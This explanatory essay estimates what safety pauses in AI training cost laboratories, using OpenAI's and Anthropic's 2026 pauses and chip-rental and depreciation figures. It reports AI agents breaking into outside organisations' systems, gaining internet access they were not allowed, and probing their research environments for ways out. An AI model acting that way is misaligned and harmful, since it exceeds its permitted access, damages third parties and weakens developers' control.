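# Can the Cost of Pausing AI Training for Safety Be Justified?

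## What a laboratory pauses, and how much money stands behind it

An AI training pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to some or all of the work a laboratory does to make its models more capable. Leading companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), do this work on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which they own or rent for billions of dollars a year. In 2026, several laboratories paused part of their training for safety reasons.

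Suppose that halfway through a training run, engineers notice the model trying to get around the limits of its test environment. They do not yet know how serious this is, and a rival may release a better model within weeks. If the laboratory pauses the run, it still pays rent on chips that are not doing their planned work, its next model is delayed, and some customers may leave. The company and its investors bear these losses first, followed by customers who wait longer for a better product. If the laboratory continues and the problem proves serious, much of the harm may fall on people with no stake in the company.

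What stopping costs depends heavily on what exactly stops.

### The uses of compute

In AI, "compute" means processing capacity, which people measure in chips, chip-hours or money. A laboratory divides it among at least six uses.

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of data in a single job that can occupy a big cluster for months. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) according to how its attempts score. RL therefore involves a lot of inference (running a model to produce output).

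Laboratories also run many experiments around these two stages. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. Evaluation also uses compute, as staff test finished and half-finished models for ability and safety.

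The last two uses are both inference. Internal inference is the laboratory's own use of its models, which has become part of how a laboratory works. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*). Inference for customers is the use that people pay for, such as answering questions and writing code.

Safety research is not a separate item in this list because, like other research, it consists of experiments, evaluations and inference. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of about 6% of research compute going to safety in one week of 2026. A laboratory that pauses for safety would normally want this research to continue or grow. But it is hard to separate from the work being paused because, as Gan points out, legitimate safety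 research can also make models more capable.

### Four kinds of pause

The mildest step is to delay the start of a training run. This leaves no run half finished, and the laboratory can use the reserved chips for other work if it has any ready.

Stopping a run that is already under way is more awkward. Engineers normally save its state at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy, but they lose the work done since then and the time it takes to get a large cluster running in sync again. A stop can cover one run, all RL runs, or every training job in the company.

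A restriction on tool use affects the six uses differently. Tool use means that a model operates other software, by executing code, opening web pages or sending requests to other machines. A laboratory that forbids this can still pre-train on a fixed body of data, but it cannot use RL to train a model to act as a software agent, and it loses many of its evaluations. If the ban extends to internal inference, its engineers also lose their coding assistants. This restriction may halt more work than stopping one pre-training run, although it doesn't affect the largest single job.

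Withholding a finished model leaves no training hardware idle. The laboratory has already used the training compute, and the chips that serve customers keep running older models. The laboratory loses the revenue the new model would have brought in, or the money it would have saved if the new model is cheaper to run.

These measures can overlap, and one announcement may contain several. The useful facts for estimating cost are which of the six uses stopped, on how many chips, and for how long.

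### How two laboratories divide their compute

Recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1*, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026. The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split from the cost lines in the filing.

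| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers thus accounted for at most 27% of the 2026 total, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. The 27% is a ceiling because it is calculated as if Anthropic's entire cost of revenue were compute. Gan, working from Anthropic's figures, puts that ceiling at 27 to 38%. Either way, most of the money goes to work that a pause could in principle affect. It is unknown how much of that money a pause on training alone would affect, because the 66% also includes experiments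 and Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express. That implies spending of about $18.8 billion for the nine months and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Part of the increase reflects higher prices as well as more compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's statement that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. The first-half shares may not hold for the third quarter.

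The best evidence on how a laboratory's research budget is divided is older and concerns OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI interpreted the last item as $2 billion incurred in 2024. It combined this with the $3 billion for training compute into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

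It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the released models. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 would cost about $374 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, which Denain and Wu put at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. They made the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese companies that had gone public, and found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

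These estimates have wide error bars for all three companies, and the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, with more waiting and more failed jobs. Still, the pattern is the same at three companies of very different size, so a laboratory that stops only its next flagship run leaves most of its research spending in place.

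A run's share of annual spending understates its share on the day it stops. The GPT-4.5 run described above cost about $3.1 million a day, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending averaged $13.7 million a day over the year. The run therefore made up 7 or 8% of the year's R&D compute spending, but nearly a quarter of the daily average while it was running, and it sat on one tightly connected cluster. A run may also fail to produce a usable model. Anthropic warns investors, in a passage quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", and that a run may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars.

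### The sector's investment and the part that one pause touches

Public arguments about pauses often start from a much larger number, the total that cloud companies and others spend on data centres and chips for AI. Epoch AI estimates that this capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, but concludes in the same analysis that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning developing and running the most advanced models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

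The two figures measure different things. Capital expenditure buys buildings and chips that will work for years, while a laboratory's compute bill is closer to rent for using some of them for one year.

In May 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI agreed to make the Colossus 1 data centre available to Anthropic. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) reports that the site has more than 300 megawatts of power capacity and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI, the AI business that built Colossus 1, has moved its core training to a successor, Colossus 2, according to a broker's report cited by Tom's Hardware. The older site still has between two and five times as many chips as estimates give for the GPT-4.5 cluster, though the chips are of mixed types.

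Anthropic's accounts give a rough measure of the spending a two-week pause would affect. At the average rate for the first half of 2026, the company spent about $690 million on compute every two weeks, including compute for serving customers. About $460 million of that went to training, research and internal use. If final training runs took a tenth of the $460 million, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, a pause confined to them would have affected about $46 million on average, and perhaps two or three times as much if it fell in the middle of a large run. All these sums roughly double at the third quarter's rate of spending. Even the largest is a tiny fraction of the sector's trillion dollars, and the sums are not in themselves losses, because the chips can do other work during a pause.

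### The net cost of a pause

What the laboratory actually loses has five parts:

*net cost = carrying cost of idle compute + cost of delay + ground lost to rivals + restart cost − value of redeployed compute*

Carrying cost is the daily loss of value, financing, rent and upkeep on hardware, whether or not anyone uses it. In this equation it covers all the compute that the pause takes off its planned job. The cost of delay is the revenue and research progress that the pause postpones. Ground lost to rivals is what the laboratory does not regain when training resumes, such as customers who have signed with a competitor or a lead of some weeks over the next laboratory. Restart cost covers the repeated work, the engineers' time and the checks before a run continues.

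The last term is what the freed chips earn or achieve elsewhere, whether in serving customers or in finding the fault that caused the pause. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing quoted by Gan, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the software it uses to place workloads on different chips and clouds. That flexibility would make the term large. But the company also warns in the filing that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also notes that some of a laboratory's models run on capacity held by its cloud partners, which the laboratory may be unable to reassign.

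The cost of a pause should not include sunk costs, which are those that no remaining decision can change. These include the price of chips already bought, the months of training already done, and any future rent that the laboratory owes whether or not it pauses. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases stood at $900.9 billion in its filing of November 10. Any of these that the company cannot cancel are sunk, because it owes the same amount whether or not it pauses.

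The equation includes rent as a convenient price for each chip-hour lost during a pause. An unused chip-hour can't be recovered, and the interrupted run will still need its hours later, when the chips could have done other work. The rent is a loss only to the extent that the chips did nothing useful during the pause.

The other terms need the same care. If the laboratory rents extra chips after the pause to catch up, that expense replaces part of the cost of delay, so the full delay should not be counted as well. Revenue lost to a competitor should be counted only once, under either delay or ground lost. If the fault would have spoiled the run anyway, the wasted training is a cost of the fault rather than the pause, and stopping early saves the compute that the run would have gone on using.

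In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory rents a cluster for $5 million a day and stops its work for 14 days, so the carrying cost is $70 million. It puts 60% of the chips to other work, worth $50 million. Delay costs it $40 million, ground lost to rivals $20 million and the restart $5 million. The net cost is 70 + 40 + 20 + 5 − 50, or $85 million. Counting rent only on the idle chips ($28 million) while still subtracting the full $50 million would give $43 million, about half the correct figure, because it credits the redeployed chips twice. Quoting the whole five-year lease as the cost would give about $9 billion.

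## The pauses of 2026 and what each one stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have published some information about which work they paused in 2026 and for how long, but nothing about how many chips the pauses affected. Nearly all of this information comes from company posts, one prospectus and press reports based on them, so it is largely the laboratories' own account.

### OpenAI's summer pause

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By August 7, OpenAI also could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework,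 requires stronger safeguards for models at the critical level during development as well as before release.

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. Right after the incident, it halted inference by its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then cleared the other jobs one at a time. The headline figure of two weeks refers to the pause in RL training on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI did not give dates for those two weeks, but they must fall between the incident and the announcement on August 18.

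OpenAI held back its largest RL run for longer. On August 18 the company called it a "planned" run that remained on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, describes it as a run that the company had paused and then restarted on August 28. The two descriptions imply different restart costs. The hold lasted at least ten days, from August 18 to August 28, and about five and a half weeks if it began when OpenAI disclosed the incident, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates to July 21. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

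*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued throughout the pause, as did other research and work on products for customers. OpenAI repeated in September that the pause "did not halt all research". The company said it had stopped RL, evaluations and tool-using inference, and did not list pre-training.

Some of the compute went to smaller runs that tested the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. Engineers built stronger isolation around research jobs. They first moved safety work into the new environments, along with alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They also extended automated monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. OpenAI has not said what it did with the chips meant for the large run in the meantime.

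OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". No laboratory has come closer to putting a price on a pause. But the phrase covers the entire rebuilding of OpenAI's research environments, and the company would presumably have had to pay for most of that even if it had kept training during the work.

The only dollar figure in circulation is for the compute OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. Forlini reports that outside experts put it at $4 million to $15 million. This is a cost of the incident rather than of a pause, because OpenAI would have had to pay it either way. It is also small compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI spends $15 million in less than three hours.

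OpenAI also acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and its release by some weeks. Nobody outside the company can say how many, because the release date was unclear even before the delay, according to Axios.

### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved release

The next pause was shorter but covered more activities. On September 20, an internal research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them internally with tools.

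It is unclear whether pre-training also stopped. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's restart announcement, which mentioned RL training and internal inference but not pre-training. That suggests either that pre-training had continued or that no large pre-training run was under way. The halt concerned internal work, and none of the reports on it describes an interruption for customers.

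OpenAI's engineers lost internal inference, including their coding assistants, and this may have hurt more than the length of the pause suggests. The loss would have been smaller for staff who could use an older model, but OpenAI has not said whether they could.

The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but OpenAI's count points to September 20.) The public learned of the restart only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, outside observers, including competitors and investors trying to judge the pause's cost, would have overestimated its length.

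OpenAI says it used some of the pause to have teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, so tool-using inference never stopped completely. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's own configuration and in widely used software, and engineers fixed them before training resumed. The engineers also improved the systems that monitor agents and shut them down. NDTV reports that OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. This restriction has outlasted the pause, and if it makes training slower or less useful, that loss will continue for as long as the rule is in place.

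This is the best-documented benefit of any of the year's pauses, although the evidence again comes from the company. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI gave no cost for the September pause, in money or in delay.

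On September 28, while training was still stopped, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI has not said what sales or savings it gave up. Two months later, KTVU's timeline of the year's incidents listed no new release date.

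### Anthropic's pause of risky training environments

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. As of July 30, the company had counted three affected organisations.

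Anthropic stopped certain cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, including tests with outside partners, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An RL environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises, with tasks, tools and a scoring rule. A laboratory trains a model in many environments, and only some involve the skills or network access that worried Anthropic. The company did not announce a stop to its other RL training or to pre-training.

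A pause of this kind may leave very little hardware idle, because engineers can remove one set of tasks and almost immediately use the same chips to train the model on the rest. The model then gets less practice in the affected skills, and the laboratory knows less about its abilities because some evaluations are missing. Anthropic has not said what share of its RL training the paused environments made up, so it is unclear whether the pause was a minor adjustment or a serious interruption.

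The RL pause lasted several weeks. The evaluations have no published end date. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which summarises the company's prospectus of October 26, mentions both measures but gives no end date for either.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and pre-training researchers to security work and paused new product features. This is the only headcount either laboratory has given for its response. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the staff moves from April, months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so some of those people would probably have moved without the pause.

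Anthropic gave no cost estimate for any of this. In the prospectus, it warned investors only that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

### Anthropic's delay to its next base model

The longest training pause that either laboratory has announced was not prompted by an incident. Anthropic postponed pre-training a new base model, the general model that later training stages refine. In its prospectus, the company said it did this to protect against theft of model weights, the parameters that a thief could copy to run the model without paying to train it. In an essay of November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added that the company also wanted better alignment before it trained the next generation.

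Anthropic told investors in October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training of its next frontier model "for more than a month". In November Amodei wrote of a delay of at least six weeks, "from November to January", in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company, argues that both statements describe a single pause, which Anthropic disclosed first as a risk and then as an act of leadership. The wording supports this, since both passages concern that model's pre-training and the security around its weights, and six weeks is more than a month.

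The delay had therefore hardly begun when the first headlines described Anthropic as having halted training. The company postponed the start of training and did not interrupt any run, so it has no lost work to repeat. The delay was still in progress at the end of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a copy of an Associated Press report, states that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

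Anthropic continued work on existing models, and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. People moved to safety and monitoring, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that they found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the vulnerabilities were, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Anthropic has not said what it did with any chips it had reserved for the run.

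The essay announced other restraints alongside the delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, but may use it immediately for safety, security and alignment research. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and was holding back some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse. The 14-day rule leaves the chips free for other work and only keeps the new model out of capabilities research, so how much it slows that research depends on how much more useful the new model is than the previous one.

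Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the prospectus, the company warned that safety measures might slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Both Amodei and the company had a reason to make the losses sound large. An executive who is asking for regulation wants to show sacrifice, and lawyers drafting a prospectus list every risk they can think of, so neither account should be treated as an estimate.

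Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough for training to begin. This is a fair objection to the claimed length of the delay. The claim that there was some delay is more credible because, as the same post concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But an outsider can't tell whether safety work delayed the run by six weeks or whether a shortage of chips or data would have made it late anyway, in which case the cost of the pause would be close to zero.

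### Withheld models and the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic held back Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, from February until June 2026, when it released a safer version. The model had already been trained. In October, Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches), which is the company's most specific statement about what a delay lost it. In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote more generally that the company had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he gave no amounts. He is not a neutral judge of what his own company gave up, but the Mythos delay lasted roughly three times as long as the six-week pre-training delay and received far less publicity.

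Soon after the June release, the United States government interrupted sales. Anthropic suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks before restoring it, to comply with export controls (legal limits on supplying technology abroad), according to Fortune (2026). In the same period, officials required OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

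The costs of the Fable 5 suspension were nearly the reverse of those of a training pause. Anthropic could continue training and keep its research on schedule, but it lost the use of a finished product that customers were already paying for. The suspension also freed the chips that had been serving the two models, though Anthropic has not said what it did with them. A suspension like this causes losses from the first day, while the losses from a training pause come months later, when the next model is released late and many other things have changed.

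For that reason the suspension ought to be the easiest of the year's interruptions to measure, yet Anthropic has not published a figure for it either. EconoTimes put the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, a period that includes both the suspension and the pause of RL environments. Working out the effect of either would require an estimate of what customers would otherwise have spent, and some of them may have moved to another Claude model.

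The other cases have no measured effect on revenue. A model whose pre-training starts in January instead of November would not bring in revenue until well into 2027, so the loss could not appear in any accounts yet.

Anthropic's share price doesn't show what the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to WPXI. But index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it to its global indexes. The prospectus had also mentioned a delay five weeks earlier. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that investors saw no great harm in the delay.

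### What the laboratories have left out

| Case | What stopped | How long | Cost disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays to frontier research", for all the security work |
| OpenAI, summer | Largest RL run | Until August 28; start of the hold undisclosed | Same statement |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | None |
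| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | From September 28; no new date found | None |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments; some cyber evaluations | Several weeks for RL; undisclosed for evaluations | About 150 staff moved, some of them earlier |
| Anthropic, next base model | Start of pre-training | At least six weeks, November to January | A "very substantial" delay; general warning to investors |
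| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | February to June | "A significant chunk" of its lead |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Sales, because of export controls | Several weeks from June | None |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how many chips any of these pauses idled, what any of them cost in dollars, or how much work the freed chips did elsewhere. Neither has published the original schedules, which outsiders would need to measure the delays. Both companies must know at least how many chips were idled, because the software that assigns jobs to chips records it. Until one of them publishes that number, anyone estimating the dollar cost has to start with the market price of the hardware.

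## What idle training hardware costs per day

A company that idles a training cluster saves part of its electricity bill, but the other costs of owning the hardware continue at nearly the same rate. An idle cluster therefore costs almost as much per day as a busy one.

### Which costs stop and which continue

Loss of value is usually the largest part of carrying cost. AI chips can run for years, but each new generation does more work for the same electricity, so older chips earn less per hour. They lose value at the same rate whether or not anyone uses them. A chip that sits idle for two weeks may wear slightly less, but its owner can't make up for those two weeks at the end of the chip's life, when an hour on it will probably be worth much less.

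Financing costs continue too. A company that borrowed to buy the cluster pays interest every day, and a company that used its own money gives up what that money could have earned elsewhere. The building and the network cost the same when the cluster is idle. Staff costs don't fall either, and engineers may well have more work during a safety pause.

Idling hardware mainly saves electricity, but it cuts only part of the electricity bill. An idle chip draws a small fraction of its maximum power, while the fans, switches and cooling equipment around it keep running. Switching everything off would save more, but the cluster would take longer to restart, and some parts tend to fail when they cool down and heat up again. Large electricity customers often pay for the size of their grid connection as well as for the energy they use.

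A laboratory that rents its chips may not save even on electricity when they are idle. Feeley (2026) points out in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* that a renter pays for the chips' loss of value, their power and the cloud provider's profit for as long as it rents. If the price is fixed, the provider keeps any savings on electricity.

Most of these costs are sunk, but they still help to price the chip-hours that a pause uses up. That price depends heavily on how many years a chip stays useful.

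### The dispute over useful life

Accountants usually spread the price of hardware evenly over its expected useful life. On this method, a $30,000 chip costs about $14 a day over a six-year life and $27 a day over a three-year life.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate their AI hardware over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). Small changes to this period can change reported profit by billions of dollars. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the period to 5.5 years for most of its servers and networking hardware, which Feeley reports cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income. The added income was about 4% of Meta's profit for the year. Amazon instead shortened the estimated useful life of some of its servers in 2025, according to National Law Review.

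Critics think the companies are too optimistic about how long chips stay economic. According to Fortune, one critic, Brightman, argues that a chip's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. By that test, he says, chips' real lives are much shorter than those in the companies' accounts. The investor Michael Burry puts them at two to three years. He estimates that using such lives could reduce the large cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion in total over several years from 2026, according to National Law Review.

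Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen the chips stay in use. Analysts at SiliconANGLE expect the large cloud companies to settle on about five years, which is already common among providers that specialise in AI. Outsiders can't easily check any of these claims against company accounts. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle don't list depreciation separately on their income statements, and that new disclosure rules take effect for most companies only in 2028.

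So far, rental prices in 2026 support the longer estimates. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said customers renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Hopper chips include the H100, which Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

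The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also found that rents had risen since January for every Nvidia model it tracked, even the six-year-old A100. The size of the rise is less certain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, while the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143% from the same data. Asianet Newsable instead gives 143% as the largest gap between actual rents and those expected under a steady six-year decline, so one of the two outlets has probably confused the measures.

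I would not read too much into one year of rising rents, is what a cautious accountant might say here, and with some reason.

Rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering. High rents during a shortage are a poor guide to what the chips will earn once supply catches up. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that "nobody knows how long that pricing power is sustained". The people making the optimistic case also have a financial interest in it, since Nvidia sells the chips, Meta owns an enormous number of them and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies.

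This disagreement affects the cost of a pause less than it might seem to. If the critics are right, chips have short useful lives, and each idle day uses up a larger share of them. If the critics are wrong because chips are scarce, the owner loses less of the chips' value each day but gives up more rent.

### The daily cost of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 100,000 current AI chips. Buyers negotiate the price of such clusters privately, so this example uses a low and a high estimate.

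The low case uses Zuckerberg's figure, which Feeley reports as roughly $15 billion per gigawatt of capacity. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, the cluster needs 200 megawatts and costs $3 billion, or $30,000 per chip. (Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, but many of its chips are older.) That is probably too low for new Nvidia chips, because the $30,000 also has to cover the buildings and power equipment.

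The high case starts from a Chinese quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, reported in SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. Such servers normally hold eight chips, so the quote works out to about $60,000 per chip at seven yuan to the dollar. SMM warns that a single quote doesn't represent the market, and American export controls probably raise the price in China. The H100 is also an older chip, so the quote is only a rough guide to the price of a newer one.

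The other inputs are assumptions: financing costs 8% of the purchase price per year, staff and upkeep cost 3%, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the idle cluster draws 30% of its full power.

| 100,000 chips | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Useful life | 5 years | 3 years |
| Loss of value per day | $1.6 million | $5.5 million |
| Financing per day | $0.7 million | $1.3 million |
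| Staff and upkeep per day | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Power per day at full load | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Total per day, running | $2.9 million | $7.7 million |
| Total per day, idle | $2.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Total per fortnight, idle | $37 million | $104 million |

Idling saves about $270,000 a day, which is 9% of the total in the low case and less than 4% in the high case. The hardware's useful life affects the daily cost far more than the electricity price does. Shortening it from five years to three in the low case would add $1.1 million a day, about four times what idling saves.

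The low case slightly overstates the loss of value because it writes off the buildings as fast as the chips. Microsoft recently extended the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The high case leaves out the buildings.

SMM's quote also allows a rough check on the dispute over useful life. The highest monthly rent SMM reports for the same kind of server is 85,000 yuan. At that rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the purchase price, not counting power, staff or interest. Anyone who buys at that price to rent the server out must expect more than three years of use, or higher rents.

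### What the same chips cost to rent

The cluster's running cost is $1.22 to $3.20 per chip-hour, averaged over all 24 hours of the day. Renting costs considerably more. The table combines market rates from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), with the cloud provider Nebius's list prices, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

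| Nvidia chip | Market rate, January 2026 | Market rate, August 2026 | Nebius on-demand price from October 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Just under $2 | Close to $3 | $4.50 |
| H200 | – | – | $5.40 |
| B200 | Just under $5 | $5.50 to $5.80 | $8.50 |
| B300 | – | – | $9.50 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. S&P Global Energy, which has begun publishing daily price assessments for chip rental, says prices vary by chip generation, provider, type of service and contract. Nebius' prices are for on-demand rental. A laboratory that signs for tens of thousands of chips over several years would normally pay less per hour.

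Renting 100,000 B200 chips at the market rate of $5.50 per chip per hour costs $13.2 million a day, or about $185 million a fortnight. At Nebius' list price, a fortnight costs $286 million. An owner that idles its own cluster for a fortnight has accounting costs of $37 million to $104 million, but these are a poor guide to its loss when chips are scarce. If it could have rented the chips out at the market rate, it has given up the $185 million, less the cost of serving the tenant.

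### Anthropic's bill as a ceiling

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the whole laboratory spent about $62 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the June quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Compute and infrastructure took 48% of that, or about $5.6 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*.

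About two thirds of the company's compute went to training, research and internal use. Leaving all of that idle for two weeks would have wasted about $570 million, enough to rent roughly 300,000 B200 chips for the same length of time at the August market rate.

This figure is an upper limit on the hardware cost of a two-week pause at that quarter's spending, because it assumes that everything except service to customers stops, including small experiments, safety research and the coding assistants that Anthropic's engineers use. None of the pauses in 2026 is known to have stopped that much.

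The estimate also assumes that the idle chips have no other use. Anthropic told investors, in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but turned to short-term compute in the September quarter because customers wanted more than it had. A company in that position could put at least some of the freed chips to work immediately.

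The ceiling excludes the cost of delay and of losing ground to rivals, and it rises with the company's spending. Anthropic's compute bill for the September quarter was $9.9 billion, or about $108 million a day. If the two-thirds share still held, the same calculation would put the ceiling at $1 billion for two weeks. Observer puts the company's commitments for the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion, or $194 million a day.

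### Stopping and restarting a run

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run. It holds the model's parameters, the statistics that the training software keeps about them, and the run's position in the data. To resume the run, engineers load the latest checkpoint onto working chips and check the connections between the chips.

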